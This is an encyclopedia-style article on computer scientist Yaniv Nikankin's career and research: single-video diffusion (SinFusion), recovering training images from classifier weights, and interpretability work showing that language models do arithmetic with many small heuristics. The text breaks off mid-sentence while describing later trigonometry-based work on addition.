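# Yaniv Nikankin: career and research, from image and video generation to the interpretability of AI models

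## Education, research groups and the ideas needed to follow the work

Yaniv Nikankin is a computer scientist who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs. He is a doctoral student at the Technion, Israel Institute of Technology, in Haifa, where Yonatan Belinkov advises him. His best-known work is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), in which he, Anja Reusch, Aaron Mueller and Belinkov found that several language models do short sums with many small rules of thumb rather than a general procedure or a table of memorised answers. He previously worked on image and video generation as a master's student of Michal Irani at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot.

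### Career

Little is public about Nikankin's years before Weizmann. On the homepage he kept as a student there, he mentions a B.Sc. in computer science and a job as a software engineer in industry, but he doesn't name the university or the employer or give dates for either. He also doesn't say when he did his M.Sc. or started his doctorate.

According to the affiliations on his papers, Nikankin was at Weizmann in 2022 and 2023, when he worked on two papers. *SinFusion* (Nikankin, Haim and Irani, 2023) trained a video generator on a single clip, and *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) recovered training images from a network's weights. He had moved to the Technion by October 2024, when the arithmetic paper came out, but no public source dates the move more precisely. He listed the Technion again on a preprint of April 2026, and he describes himself as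 a PhD student in its natural language processing lab.

At Weizmann, Nikankin wrote that he studied the properties and internals of neural networks "with a focus on memorization and unlearning". Unlearning means making a trained model lose specific information without retraining it from scratch. He now says he works on scaling up mechanistic interpretability across language, vision and biology. This branch of interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation part by part. He says he wants more robust techniques that also work on complex tasks, and that his ultimate goal is better models that can be interpreted automatically.

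The break is smaller than it looks. "Internals" were a topic from the start, and memorisation came back in the arithmetic paper, which is about whether a model has learned a method or memorised the answers. Only unlearning dropped out, and none of the papers listed below is about it.

### The two groups

Irani's group works on computer vision, and Nikankin's two Weizmann papers belong to separate lines of its research. One involves building models that learn from a single image or video instead of the enormous collection usually needed. The other involves studying how much of the training data a network keeps in its weights. Niv Haim, joint first author of both papers, had already led studies on each subject.

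According to the Israel Young Academy, Belinkov earned his doctorate at MIT in 2018 and then held a postdoctoral post at Harvard. The academy lists his interests as the internal mechanisms of AI models, their robustness and safety, and ways to control them. Besides interpretability and robustness, the Technion NLP Lab also works on language processing for the humanities, Hebrew and Arabic, and biological language models, which are networks trained on sequences such as proteins instead of sentences. The lab's work on these models explains how a student in a language lab came to write about proteins. In the Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026), Belinkov says he also aims to detect a model's false answers in advance and to erase knowledge from a model for privacy or security. He was then on sabbatical at Harvard's Kempner Institute, one of four places in the Boston area where Nikankin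 announced talks for December 2025.

Nikankin's talk of "scaling up" also fits a concern within the group. In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, a short conference talk, Belinkov (2025) conceded that the field had so far dealt with simple tasks and small models, and that the research took a great deal of work. He called for automation, better algorithms and better evaluation. Two of his main examples were papers on which Nikankin is first author: the arithmetic paper, as an example of a scientific insight, and the group's work on images, as an example of fixing a fault with few resources.

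### Papers, collaborators and funding

Four more papers followed the arithmetic one in 2025 and 2026. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) asked why models that take both images and text do worse on the images. A 2025 workshop paper, which the computer science bibliography dblp lists with seven authors, was an entry in a shared task (a contest in which teams work on the same problem) on locating the parts of a model that do a given job. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), whose first author is Gal Kesten-Pomeranz, is about how protein models detect repeated stretches. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied which steps in a model's written reasoning matter to its answer.

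| Year | Paper | Venue | Co-authors | His place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *SinFusion* | ICML 2023 | Niv Haim, Michal Irani | First of three, equal with Haim |
| 2023 | *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* | NeurIPS 2023 | Gon Buzaglo, Niv Haim, Gilad Yehudai, Gal Vardi, Yakir Oz, Michal Irani | Sixth of seven |
| 2024 | *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* | ICLR 2025 | Anja Reusch, Aaron Mueller, Yonatan Belinkov | First of four |
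| 2025 | *Same Task, Different Circuits* | NeurIPS 2025 | Dana Arad, Yossi Gandelsman, Yonatan Belinkov | First of four |
| 2025 | *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* | BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025 | Dana Arad, Itay Itzhak, Anja Reusch, Adi Simhi, Gal Kesten-Pomeranz, Yonatan Belinkov | First of seven |
| 2026 | *Induction Meets Biology* | Preprint, February | Gal Kesten-Pomeranz, Anja Reusch, Tomer Tsaban, Ora Schueler-Furman, Yonatan Belinkov | Second of six |
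| 2026 | *Reasoning Models Know What's Important* | Preprint, April | Martin Tutek, Tomer Ashuach, Jonathan Rosenfeld, Yonatan Belinkov | First of five |

ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR are the three main conferences in machine learning. Nikankin also says he contributed to MIB, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, which ICML accepted in 2025. The shared task in the table used MIB. Belinkov is last author, the usual position for the head of a group, on every Technion paper in the list, and Reusch is on three of the five. Other co-authors came from outside the lab. Gandelsman, of UC Berkeley, gave a talk there in October 2024 and was a co-author by the following June.

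The Israel Science Foundation, the Azrieli Foundation, the European Research Council and the American funder Open Philanthropy funded the arithmetic paper. Open Philanthropy's contribution was an "AI Alignment grant", for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and the reasoning paper lists it under that name, along with the Israel Science Foundation, the European Research Council and an academic award from Google's Gemini programme. Nikankin also held a scholarship for doctoral students in data science and artificial intelligence from VATAT, the planning and budgeting committee of Israel's Council for Higher Education.

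The alignment grant supported a group's research, so it does not show Nikankin's own position on AI risk. Buzaglo and colleagues mentioned a potential privacy risk when networks memorise their training data. In the impact statement of *Induction Meets Biology*, the co-authors wrote that they saw no societal consequences they needed to highlight.

### Inside a transformer

All the Technion papers examine the inner workings of transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in a text and scores every possible next piece of text. The program running it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

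One prompt from the arithmetic paper, "226 − 68 =", can serve for almost every idea that follows. The model does not receive it as a string of characters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, each whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so this prompt has four: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The right continuation, 158, is one token too. (In a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, small patches of the picture become tokens of a sort and join the same sequence.)

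Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama3-8B. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back to them. An activation is any number or list of numbers the network computes along the way, so activations vary with the prompt. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The Weizmann work on training images searched the weights, while most of the Technion work studies activations.

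Each layer has two kinds of parts. One is the attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. The model has to produce its answer from the position of the equals sign, but the list of numbers there initially holds no information about 226 or 68, so some head must bring it over. In these models, a head can only move information from earlier positions to later ones, so the position of 226 never receives anything from 68.

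The second part is the feed-forward layer, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of MLP neurons. Each one responds to some inputs and not to others, and each has a fixed vector, a list of numbers of its own, that it adds to the layer's output in proportion to how strongly it responds. Leaving out small constant terms,

output of the MLP = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

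where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ its vector. A neuron with activation 2 adds twice its vector, and one with activation 0 adds nothing. Nikankin and colleagues give the example of a neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B that responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. It responds to "226 − 68 =", and would do so just as well to other pairs of numbers with a difference in that range.

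Such a neuron ultimately changes the logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose only two tokens were possible, 158 with a logit of 5 and 157 with a logit of 3. The gap of 2 makes 158 about 7.4 times as likely, so their probabilities are roughly 88% and 12%. Several small additions to a logit can therefore determine which token is most likely, even if each has little effect alone.

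### Taking it apart

A circuit is a small subset of a model's components that carries out most of the computation for one task. For the subtraction above, the circuit might be a few attention heads that bring the two numbers and the minus sign to the final position, together with the MLPs that turn them into 158. Researchers choose what counts as a component. In the arithmetic paper, Nikankin and his co-authors started with whole MLPs and then moved to neurons, while in the work on images they treated single neurons as components from the start.

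Researchers usually find the circuit through an experiment called activation patching. The researcher first runs the model on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38, and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, but replaces one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with its stored value from the first prompt. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, that head matters to the answer. If neither probability changes, the head probably does not matter, although another part of the model may have compensated for the replacement. The researcher repeats this for every component and averages the results over many prompts.

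Patching components one at a time is feasible for a thousand attention heads but hardly feasible for the several hundred thousand neurons of a mid-sized model. For the image study, Nikankin and colleagues therefore used an approximation. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the output would change with each activation, to estimate the effect of patching each component, and it computes these estimates for all components in parallel.

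Ablation is a blunter method than patching. Researchers switch a component off and see what the model can no longer do. There are several ways to do this, and the papers use more than one. Researchers can set an activation to zero, as Nikankin and his co-authors did with groups of arithmetic neurons. But the component may never take the value zero in normal use, so the rest of the model may break for reasons unrelated to the task. Researchers can instead replace the activation with its average over many prompts, which keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what is particular to one of them, such as the numbers 226 and 68. They can also replace it with the value from a different prompt, as in patching.

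Ablation also gives the standard test of a finished circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the model's performance survives. This share is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Each term is a score on the task. In the arithmetic paper, the score is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so the full model scores 1 on each prompt it gets right. If the model with everything ablated scored 0.2 and the circuit alone scored 0.84, faithfulness would be (0.84 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.8. In the image study, the score is the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. That study also replaces the ablated parts with values from another prompt, while the arithmetic study used averages. A faithfulness of 0.8 therefore doesn't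 mean quite the same thing in the two papers. In either case, high faithfulness establishes where the computation happens, but researchers still have to work out what the parts are doing.

The last tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. To find where "158" first appears inside the model, Nikankin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and position to pick the answer out of 1,000 possible numbers, then tested the probes on sums not used in training. If the probe at the equals sign succeeds in one layer but the probes there in earlier layers fail, the answer became readable at about that layer.

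A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but only an intervention such as patching or ablation can support the claim that the model uses it. A probe may also compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations. One check, which Nikankin and colleagues ran in the reasoning study, is to train the same sort of probe on a model with random weights. Because that model is untrained, the probe's accuracy on it cannot come from anything the model learned.

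## Weizmann, 2022 to 2023: generating video from one clip and recovering training images

Nikankin's two Weizmann papers are both about how much a network keeps of its training data, though neither uses circuits or probes. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* studies this directly, while in *SinFusion* it was a practical problem, because the network had to learn from one clip without simply replaying it.

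### Diffusion on a single image

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. To train one, researchers take an image x₀, mix it with random noise ε and have a neural network guess the noise. The mixing formula is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where t is the step and ᾱₜ is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 (almost all image) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as t rises. At ᾱₜ = 0.64, a pixel of value 0.5 that draws a noise value of −1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1), or −0.2. The network receives xₜ and t and returns a guess ε̂. Training reduces the squared error, averaged over many images, steps and noise draws:

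loss = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the image, the program removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat until a clean picture remains. SinFusion does this in 50 rounds.

Such models normally learn from huge collections. A model trained on a single image can easily minimize its loss by reproducing that image, which is useless. When Nikankin and colleagues trained a standard diffusion network on large crops of one picture, it reproduced the crops. They suspected that the cause was the network's receptive field, the region of the input that can influence one output pixel. In the standard network, this region is the whole image, because attention layers connect every position to every other, and downsampling layers shrink the picture inside the network so that each later layer covers more of it.

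They removed both kinds of layer. Losing attention hurts image quality, so they built the network from 16 ConvNext blocks, a convolutional design that performs as well as attention on many vision tasks. A convolution computes each output from a small neighbourhood, so the receptive field grows only with the number of blocks. That number was a compromise, since shallower networks produced more varied but blurry samples. They trained on random crops of about 95% of the image, large enough to preserve the overall layout.

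They also changed the loss so that the single-image network predicts the clean crop x₀ instead of the noise. For a given xₜ and t, the mixing formula converts either one into the other, so the change mostly affects how much errors at different noise levels count. Predicting x₀ produced better images with much less training. When the team undid their changes to the network one at a time, restoring the resampling layers brought the copying back completely, and restoring attention made the samples worse and less varied.

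*SinGAN* (2019), an earlier single-image generator of a different type, had already used a small receptive field for the same purpose. Kamb and Ganguli later gave a theory of why this works in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024). A diffusion network that minimised its loss perfectly could output only its training images. They showed that a network can't reach that minimum if it processes only local neighbourhoods and treats a patch the same way wherever it lies, so it assembles new images from training patches instead. Their formulas predicted the outputs of convolution-only networks with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 on four datasets, where 1 would be perfect, but only about 0.77 for networks with attention. Although these networks were trained on ordinary datasets rather than a single image, the theory supports the team's guess about receptive fields.

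### From one image to a video

For video, Nikankin and colleagues trained three of these networks separately on the same clip. The Predictor generates a new frame from a neighbouring one. In training it receives a clean frame, a noisy copy of another frame up to three places earlier or later, and the size of the gap between them. It predicts the noise, unlike the other two networks, because that worked better there. The Projector is a single-image model trained on crops from all the frames, so it learns how frames look but not their order. The Interpolator learns to fill in the frame between two others.

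Suppose a clip ends at frame 30 and the user wants frame 31. The program stacks frame 30 with an image of pure noise and sets the gap to +1. Over 50 steps, the Predictor turns the noise into a draft of frame 31. The draft usually has small flaws, so the program adds three steps' worth of noise to it and the Projector removes that noise, which makes the draft's patches look more like those in the real frames. The program then uses the corrected frame 31 in place of frame 30 to generate frame 32. Without the correction, the flaws build up from frame to frame and badly degrade the video.

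Because each frame starts from fresh noise, two runs from the same frame soon diverge. Setting the gap to −1 extends the clip backward in time. In one example, this makes flying balloons land, which they never do in the original. At a resolution of 144 × 256, training took about 5.5 hours for the Predictor and 2.5 hours for the Projector on one GPU.

### How well it worked

The team's main claim was that SinFusion learns how things in a clip move and can apply this to frames it has never seen. To test this, they trained it on 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 consecutive frames of a video, then had it predict the frame that followed each of 100 frames sampled from the rest. They scored the predictions by PSNR, which measures how closely two images match pixel by pixel.

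The team knew of no other method that predicted frames from a single video, so they compared SinFusion with a baseline that repeats the current frame. This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because most of a typical frame is static background. SinFusion beat it at every training size, even with only four frames. SinFusion improved with more training frames while the baseline stayed flat, and its lead widened when the team sped the videos up by dropping frames. The network had clearly learned something about motion, but it is hard to judge how much, because the baseline was so simple and every test frame came from the same video as the training frames.

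The team also measured how varied the generated videos were. An older diversity score measured how much each pixel varied across samples, but randomly shifted copies of the original video could score well on it, so the team replaced it with two measures of their own. Both match every block of 3 × 3 pixels over three frames in a generated video to the closest block in the original. If the video copies large chunks, neighbouring blocks have neighbouring matches, and a map of the matches' locations compresses well. NNFDIV is a score from 0 to 1 based on how well this map compresses, and a higher score means less copying of large chunks. NNFDIST is the average squared colour difference between each block and its match.

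The third measure, SVFID, came from *Hierarchical Patch VAE-GAN* (2020), which introduced the rival method HP-VAE-GAN. SVFID passes both videos through a network trained to recognise actions and compares the statistics of the resulting activations.

| Test clips | Method | NNFDIV (higher is better) | NNFDIST (lower is better) | SVFID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP-VAE-GAN | VGPNN | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.0072 |
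| HP-VAE-GAN | HP-VAE-GAN | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.0081 |
| HP-VAE-GAN | SinFusion | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.0107 |
| SinGAN-GIF | VGPNN | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.0058 |
| SinGAN-GIF | SinGAN-GIF | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.0119 |
| SinGAN-GIF | SinFusion | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.0090 |

VGPNN, the Irani group's earlier method, needs no training (Haim, Feinstein and colleagues, *Diverse Generation from a Single Video Made Possible*, 2021). The program adds noise to a coarse version of the clip, replaces every patch with its nearest match in the original, and repeats this at finer scales. It took 18 seconds, compared with nearly eight days for HP-VAE-GAN. Because it copies patches from the original, it scores well on resemblance and badly on diversity.

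Nikankin and colleagues wrote that SinFusion outperformed HP-VAE-GAN "in both quality and diversity" on the HP-VAE-GAN clips. That is true if quality is measured by NNFDIST. On SVFID, SinFusion did worst of the three methods, scoring 0.0107 against HP-VAE-GAN's 0.0081. On the SinGAN-GIF clips, it ranked between the other two methods on every measure. The team's verdict that SinFusion had the best trade-off on both sets is therefore a judgement about how to weigh the three measures, two of which the team designed.

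SinFusion's weak SVFID could reflect generalisation beyond the training clip, although poor quality would also raise the score. The team made a similar argument for single images, where SinFusion also lost to its rivals on the equivalent score. They said the model generalises beyond the patches of the training image, which a score based on resemblance penalises. The training data also differed, because time and memory limits restricted HP-VAE-GAN and VGPNN to the first 13 frames of each HP-VAE-GAN clip, while SinFusion trained on longer stretches.

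Nikankin and colleagues admitted that SinFusion, like other single-video methods, works only when the camera moves little. It can also break up large objects with many moving parts, or lose pieces of them, because it has "no notion of semantics" and doesn't represent a body and its limbs as one thing.

### Other single-image models and later work

Two other groups built single-image diffusion models at about the same time, and both also shrank the receptive field to prevent memorisation. *SinDDM* (Kulikov, Yadin and colleagues, 2022) generates pictures from coarse to fine, usually at four or five scales, with each output pixel depending on a region of 35 × 35 pixels, and lets users steer the result with text. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) used one scale in *SinDiffusion*, as SinFusion does, and found that too small a receptive field loses the structure of the image. Nikankin and colleagues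 called SinFusion the first diffusion model trained on a single image or video. It is hard to say which of the three concurrent papers was first for images, but neither of the others dealt with video.

*Deep Internal Learning*, a 2023 survey by Tirer, Giryes and colleagues, describes two ways to learn from one input: training a network from scratch, as SinFusion does, or adapting one already trained on a large collection. Much of the later work on single clips takes the second approach. *When Distillation Breaks Motion Control* (2025) credits the Tune-A-Video method with starting this work by tuning a pretrained image generator on one reference video. Adapting is quick; the method in *One-Shot Learning Meets Depth Diffusion in Multi-Object Videos* (2024) needs about ten minutes of tuning per clip, while SinFusion needed hours.

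The goal has also changed. Users of these tools generally want to put a clip's motion in a new scene that they describe in words, whereas SinFusion produced more of the same scene. Copying is still a problem, though. According to *MotionMatcher* (2025), the usual ways of tuning carry over the clip's content along with its motion. One way to avoid this, used in *Characterizing Motion Encoding in Video Diffusion Timesteps* (2025), is to tune the model only for the early, noisiest steps of generation, so that it picks up the motion but not the appearance.

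### Recovering training images from weights

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, on which Nikankin is sixth author, builds on a method that Haim, Irani and three others published in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) for networks that sort images into two classes. In May 2023, *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* extended the method to more classes; Nikankin is not an author of that paper. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* added other kinds of loss and a study of what makes a network vulnerable to reconstruction.

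The method relies on an equation that holds when training has finished. It is easiest to derive for a network trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Training then minimises

total loss = ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where ℓᵢ is the error on training example i, θ is the list of all the weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. Once training has converged, the gradient of this total with respect to the weights is zero. The penalty contributes λθ to the gradient. Each example contributes ℓᵢ′gᵢ, where ℓᵢ′ measures how fast the error changes with the network's output and gᵢ how fast that output changes with each weight. Setting the sum to zero and solving for θ gives

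θ = c₁g₁ + … + cₙgₙ, with cᵢ = −ℓᵢ′/λ

The trained weights are thus a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example, and each gradient depends on that example's image. An example that the network fits almost perfectly has a cᵢ near zero and contributes almost nothing to the sum. Earlier theorems give an equation of the same form for certain classifiers trained for a very long time without weight decay, where only the examples nearest the boundary between classes contribute.

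To recover the images, Buzaglo and colleagues started from random noise images and random coefficients and adjusted both to shrink the mismatch

‖θ − (c₁g₁ + … + cₘgₘ)‖²

where m, the number of guessed images, was twice the number of real ones. They assumed nothing about the images except the range of their pixel values. Counting equations suggests why this might work. Their network for 500 images had about 4.1 million weights, each of which supplies one equation, while 500 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels contain about 1.5 million numbers. They typically ran the search 100 times with different settings, then compared the results with the real training images. A reconstruction was "good" if it scored above 0.4 on SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. They chose that threshold by eye.

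They obtained 101 good reconstructions from a network trained on 500 images in ten classes, and 40 from a network trained on 500 images in two classes. They attribute this to the larger number of boundaries between classes, which leaves more images close to one. In an appendix experiment, also with 500 images in total, the ratio was larger, at over six to one.

The result on weight decay is more surprising, since practitioners use it to discourage overfitting. The 2022 method had worked only on networks whose first layer started from unusually small weights. Buzaglo and colleagues found that weight decay made recovery possible from ordinary starting weights, and at some strengths it produced considerably more good reconstructions than small starting weights did. It also let them recover images from a convolutional network, which the 2022 team had failed to do. The derivation partly explains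 why, since with weight decay the equation holds approximately as soon as the gradient is small, while without it training may take impractically long to get close. Weight decay also left more images near the boundary.

These experiments were small. The networks had a few layers and trained for about a million passes over a few hundred images. The ten-class network classified only 32% of new images correctly. The largest test used 5,000 training images and networks ten times as wide, and only a few dozen reconstructions passed the threshold. The team also used the original images to pick out the good reconstructions, and an attacker would not have those images. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) removed the need for the originals by clustering the candidates from many runs. They recovered higher-resolution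 images from small classifiers built on top of large pretrained models, though with only 100 training images.

Later work has disputed how reliable the method is. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that, if the attacker knows nothing about the data, infinitely many other sets of images can satisfy the equations equally well, some of them arbitrarily far from the real ones. In their experiments, reconstruction failed entirely when they shifted all the training pixels by a large constant unknown to the attacker. The method therefore depended heavily on the assumption about pixel range, which had looked harmless in 2023. They also concluded that closer convergence makes a network harder to attack, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 explanation of weight decay. But their proofs are about which solutions exist, while Buzaglo and colleagues reported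 which ones a search found when it started in the right range.

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can approximately recover the training data with high probability in a simpler case, where the network has two layers, is wide enough, and only its last layer is trained. The proof assumes that the data lie on a sphere of known radius, so it doesn't contradict Refael and colleagues. Irani's group has meanwhile used the same equations for an easier task, determining whether a given image was in the training set. In that paper, *ImpMIA* (2025), she and her co-authors wrote that reconstruction was still limited to simple models and at most a few thousand training examples.

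## Technion, 2024: how language models do short sums

At the Technion, Nikankin took the question of memorisation from images to arithmetic. A language model that correctly continues "226 − 68 =" might have learned a general procedure, like the column subtraction children learn at school. Or it might have memorised answers from its training text, in which case it should fail on sums it hasn't seen. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues found that models instead use many small rules, which they called a "bag of heuristics".

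They studied four open models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) without training them further in arithmetic. The most detailed results are for Llama3-8B. With numbers up to 300, it got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of whole-number divisions.

### Where the answer comes from

The team first patched whole components, using 100 prompts per operation, all of which the model had answered correctly. They scored each component by how much patching it raised the probability of the other prompt's answer and lowered the probability of the right answer. If a patch doubles the probability of 38 and halves the probability of 158, the component scores 1.

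The circuit needed only six attention heads for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. Three heads served all four operations, each copying one token to the final position. A head in layer 16 copied the first number, one in layer 15 copied the second number and one in layer 2 copied the operator. When the team stopped earlier tokens from influencing the positions these heads copied from, the circuit worked as well as before, so the heads carry the numbers and the operator but no partial results.

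The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96. That is high, but faithfulness is a ratio of logits, not an accuracy. If the right answer had a logit of 24 and a wrong one had 25, the ratio would be 0.96, but the model would still rank the wrong answer higher.

The probes recovered the answer accurately only at the final position, and only from layer 16 on. Beyond that point, the circuit consists of MLPs, apart from a few attention heads for multiplication and division, so the MLPs must produce the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues patched single neurons in these layers, they found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Each operation had its own set, and any two sets overlapped by only about half.

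The first MLP also matters, but it works on each number separately. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and a third to numbers ending in 8. Later neurons can build on these properties.

### From neurons to rules

The team plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many plots had clear patterns, such as the diagonal band in the layer-24 neuron's plot for results between 150 and 180. The team then applied the model's final output step directly to each neuron's vector, a technique called the logit lens, to see which answers the vector favours.

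Many neurons promote answers that match the condition they respond to. A neuron in layer 29 responds when the result of a subtraction is a multiple of 8, and the numbers it promotes most include 192, 384 and 288, all multiples of 8. A neuron in layer 30 responds when the two numbers are equal, and promotes 0. Nikankin and his co-authors called these direct heuristics. In indirect heuristics, the neuron responds to just one of the two numbers, and its vector often holds information for later layers instead of an answer.

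An invented example shows how such rules can produce 158. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another does the same for every number ending in 8, and a third for every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Then the logit of 158 rises by 3, and no other number's rises by more than 2. None of these neurons has computed 226 − 68, although each must respond to some property of the result. The real model uses far more neurons, and their contributions are unequal and imperfect.

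To go beyond examples, Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of rule by looking at the plots:

- a number or the result lies in a certain range
- it leaves a certain remainder
- it has certain digits in certain places
- the two numbers are equal
- the result is one of a few unrelated values (for division only)

A program then tested every important neuron against every rule. If k prompts satisfied a rule, the program compared them with the k prompts on which the neuron was most active. For direct heuristics, it instead ranked the prompts by the neuron's activation multiplied by its effect on the right answer. An overlap above 0.6 counted as a match, and a neuron could match several rules. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation.

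That figure depends on a threshold that the authors chose by hand to balance false matches against missed ones. The threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron that responded at random would overlap by about 0.5 with the rule that the first number is even, because half of all prompts fit it, but by only about 0.03 with a rule that covers one prompt in 30. Testing many rules also gives each neuron many chances to match one. The classification therefore only describes how neurons respond, and the claim that the model uses these rules depends on the ablations.

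### Removing the rules

In one ablation experiment, the team switched off all the neurons that matched a given rule and tested the model on 100 prompts that satisfied the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that satisfied the rule. It fell less on average on the others, as expected if the rules are specific.

Nikankin and his co-authors give two reasons why accuracy didn't collapse. Some neurons don't respond to prompts that fit their rule, so removing them has little effect on those prompts. Each prompt also fits many rules, so the remaining neurons still favour the right answer.

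The other experiment dealt with that redundancy by starting from the prompt. For "226 − 68 =", the team listed the rules that fit the two numbers and the result, then switched off the neurons that matched those rules best. In all four models, this hurt accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons that matched other rules. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment's, because the team could predict from the rules alone which neurons a particular sum would need. It doesn't show that the rules describe everything those neurons do.

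### Wrong answers and the course of training

A bag of rules could fail because too few rules apply to a sum, or because the rules that apply don't favour the right answer enough. The team compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so a simple shortage of rules can't explain the errors. The matching neurons in those sums added less to the logit of the right answer, but the difference was small. The measurement also leaves out how much the neurons favour the wrong answer that wins, which affects whether the model makes an error.

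To see when the rules form, Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies of the model saved throughout its training. They examined it every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest copy with good arithmetic, to the end at step 143,000. The final set of rule neurons built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would remain at the end accounted for an average of 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an older method.

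The team did not examine the first 16% of Pythia's training, and an earlier method could have appeared and disappeared in that time. Even when fully trained, Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right on the team's bare prompts, and the ablations were run on sums it had answered correctly.

### Conclusions, limits and reception

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture, because adjusting activations in a trained model wouldn't replace the method it uses for arithmetic. They also suggested that models may settle too early on simple strategies. Both ideas are reasonable, but the team didn't test them by training models differently.

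Nikankin and his co-authors named two limits. People defined the rule types, so the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognise. The unclassified neurons may follow rules that nobody has thought of. The models also read a number such as 226 as one token, while column subtraction depends on separate digits. A model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

The models tested date from 2021 to 2024, and each had to answer immediately, in a single token. A model that writes out its working can break a sum into easier steps, and one with access to a calculator needn't do the sum itself. The result therefore doesn't show a limit on the mathematics that 2026 models can do.

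In his 2025 talk, Belinkov placed the finding between memorisation and generalisation and added that "maybe this suggests something broader about language models". The arithmetic paper cites some support for this, concurrent work that found many heuristics in a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game. But arithmetic and one board game are limited evidence for a claim about language models in general.

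### Waves, clocks and lookup tables

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) described the same kind of sums in terms of waves in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They studied GPT-2-XL, an older model, after training it further on sums until it got 99.7% right. A Fourier feature represents a number by its position on a repeating wave. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers separates odd from even, one that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit, and a very long one gives only a rough idea of size.

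They found that the model combines a rough estimate from slow waves with exact information from fast ones. To test this, they filtered out one kind of wave at a time and measured accuracy:

| Parts filtered | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the explanation. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

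Nikankin and colleagues replied that this was "only a partial view", since the four operations involve many other features and rules. They also objected that the model had received extra training on sums. That objection is weakened by Zhou and colleagues' finding of similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 after showing them only four worked examples. The two teams' findings conflict more sharply on attention, which did much of the computation of the last digit in GPT-2-XL, while in Llama3-8B the main heads only copied tokens. The teams may have found different methods in different models.

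Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and proposed an actual algorithm. They studied addition of numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and found that the models represent a number a approximately by nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

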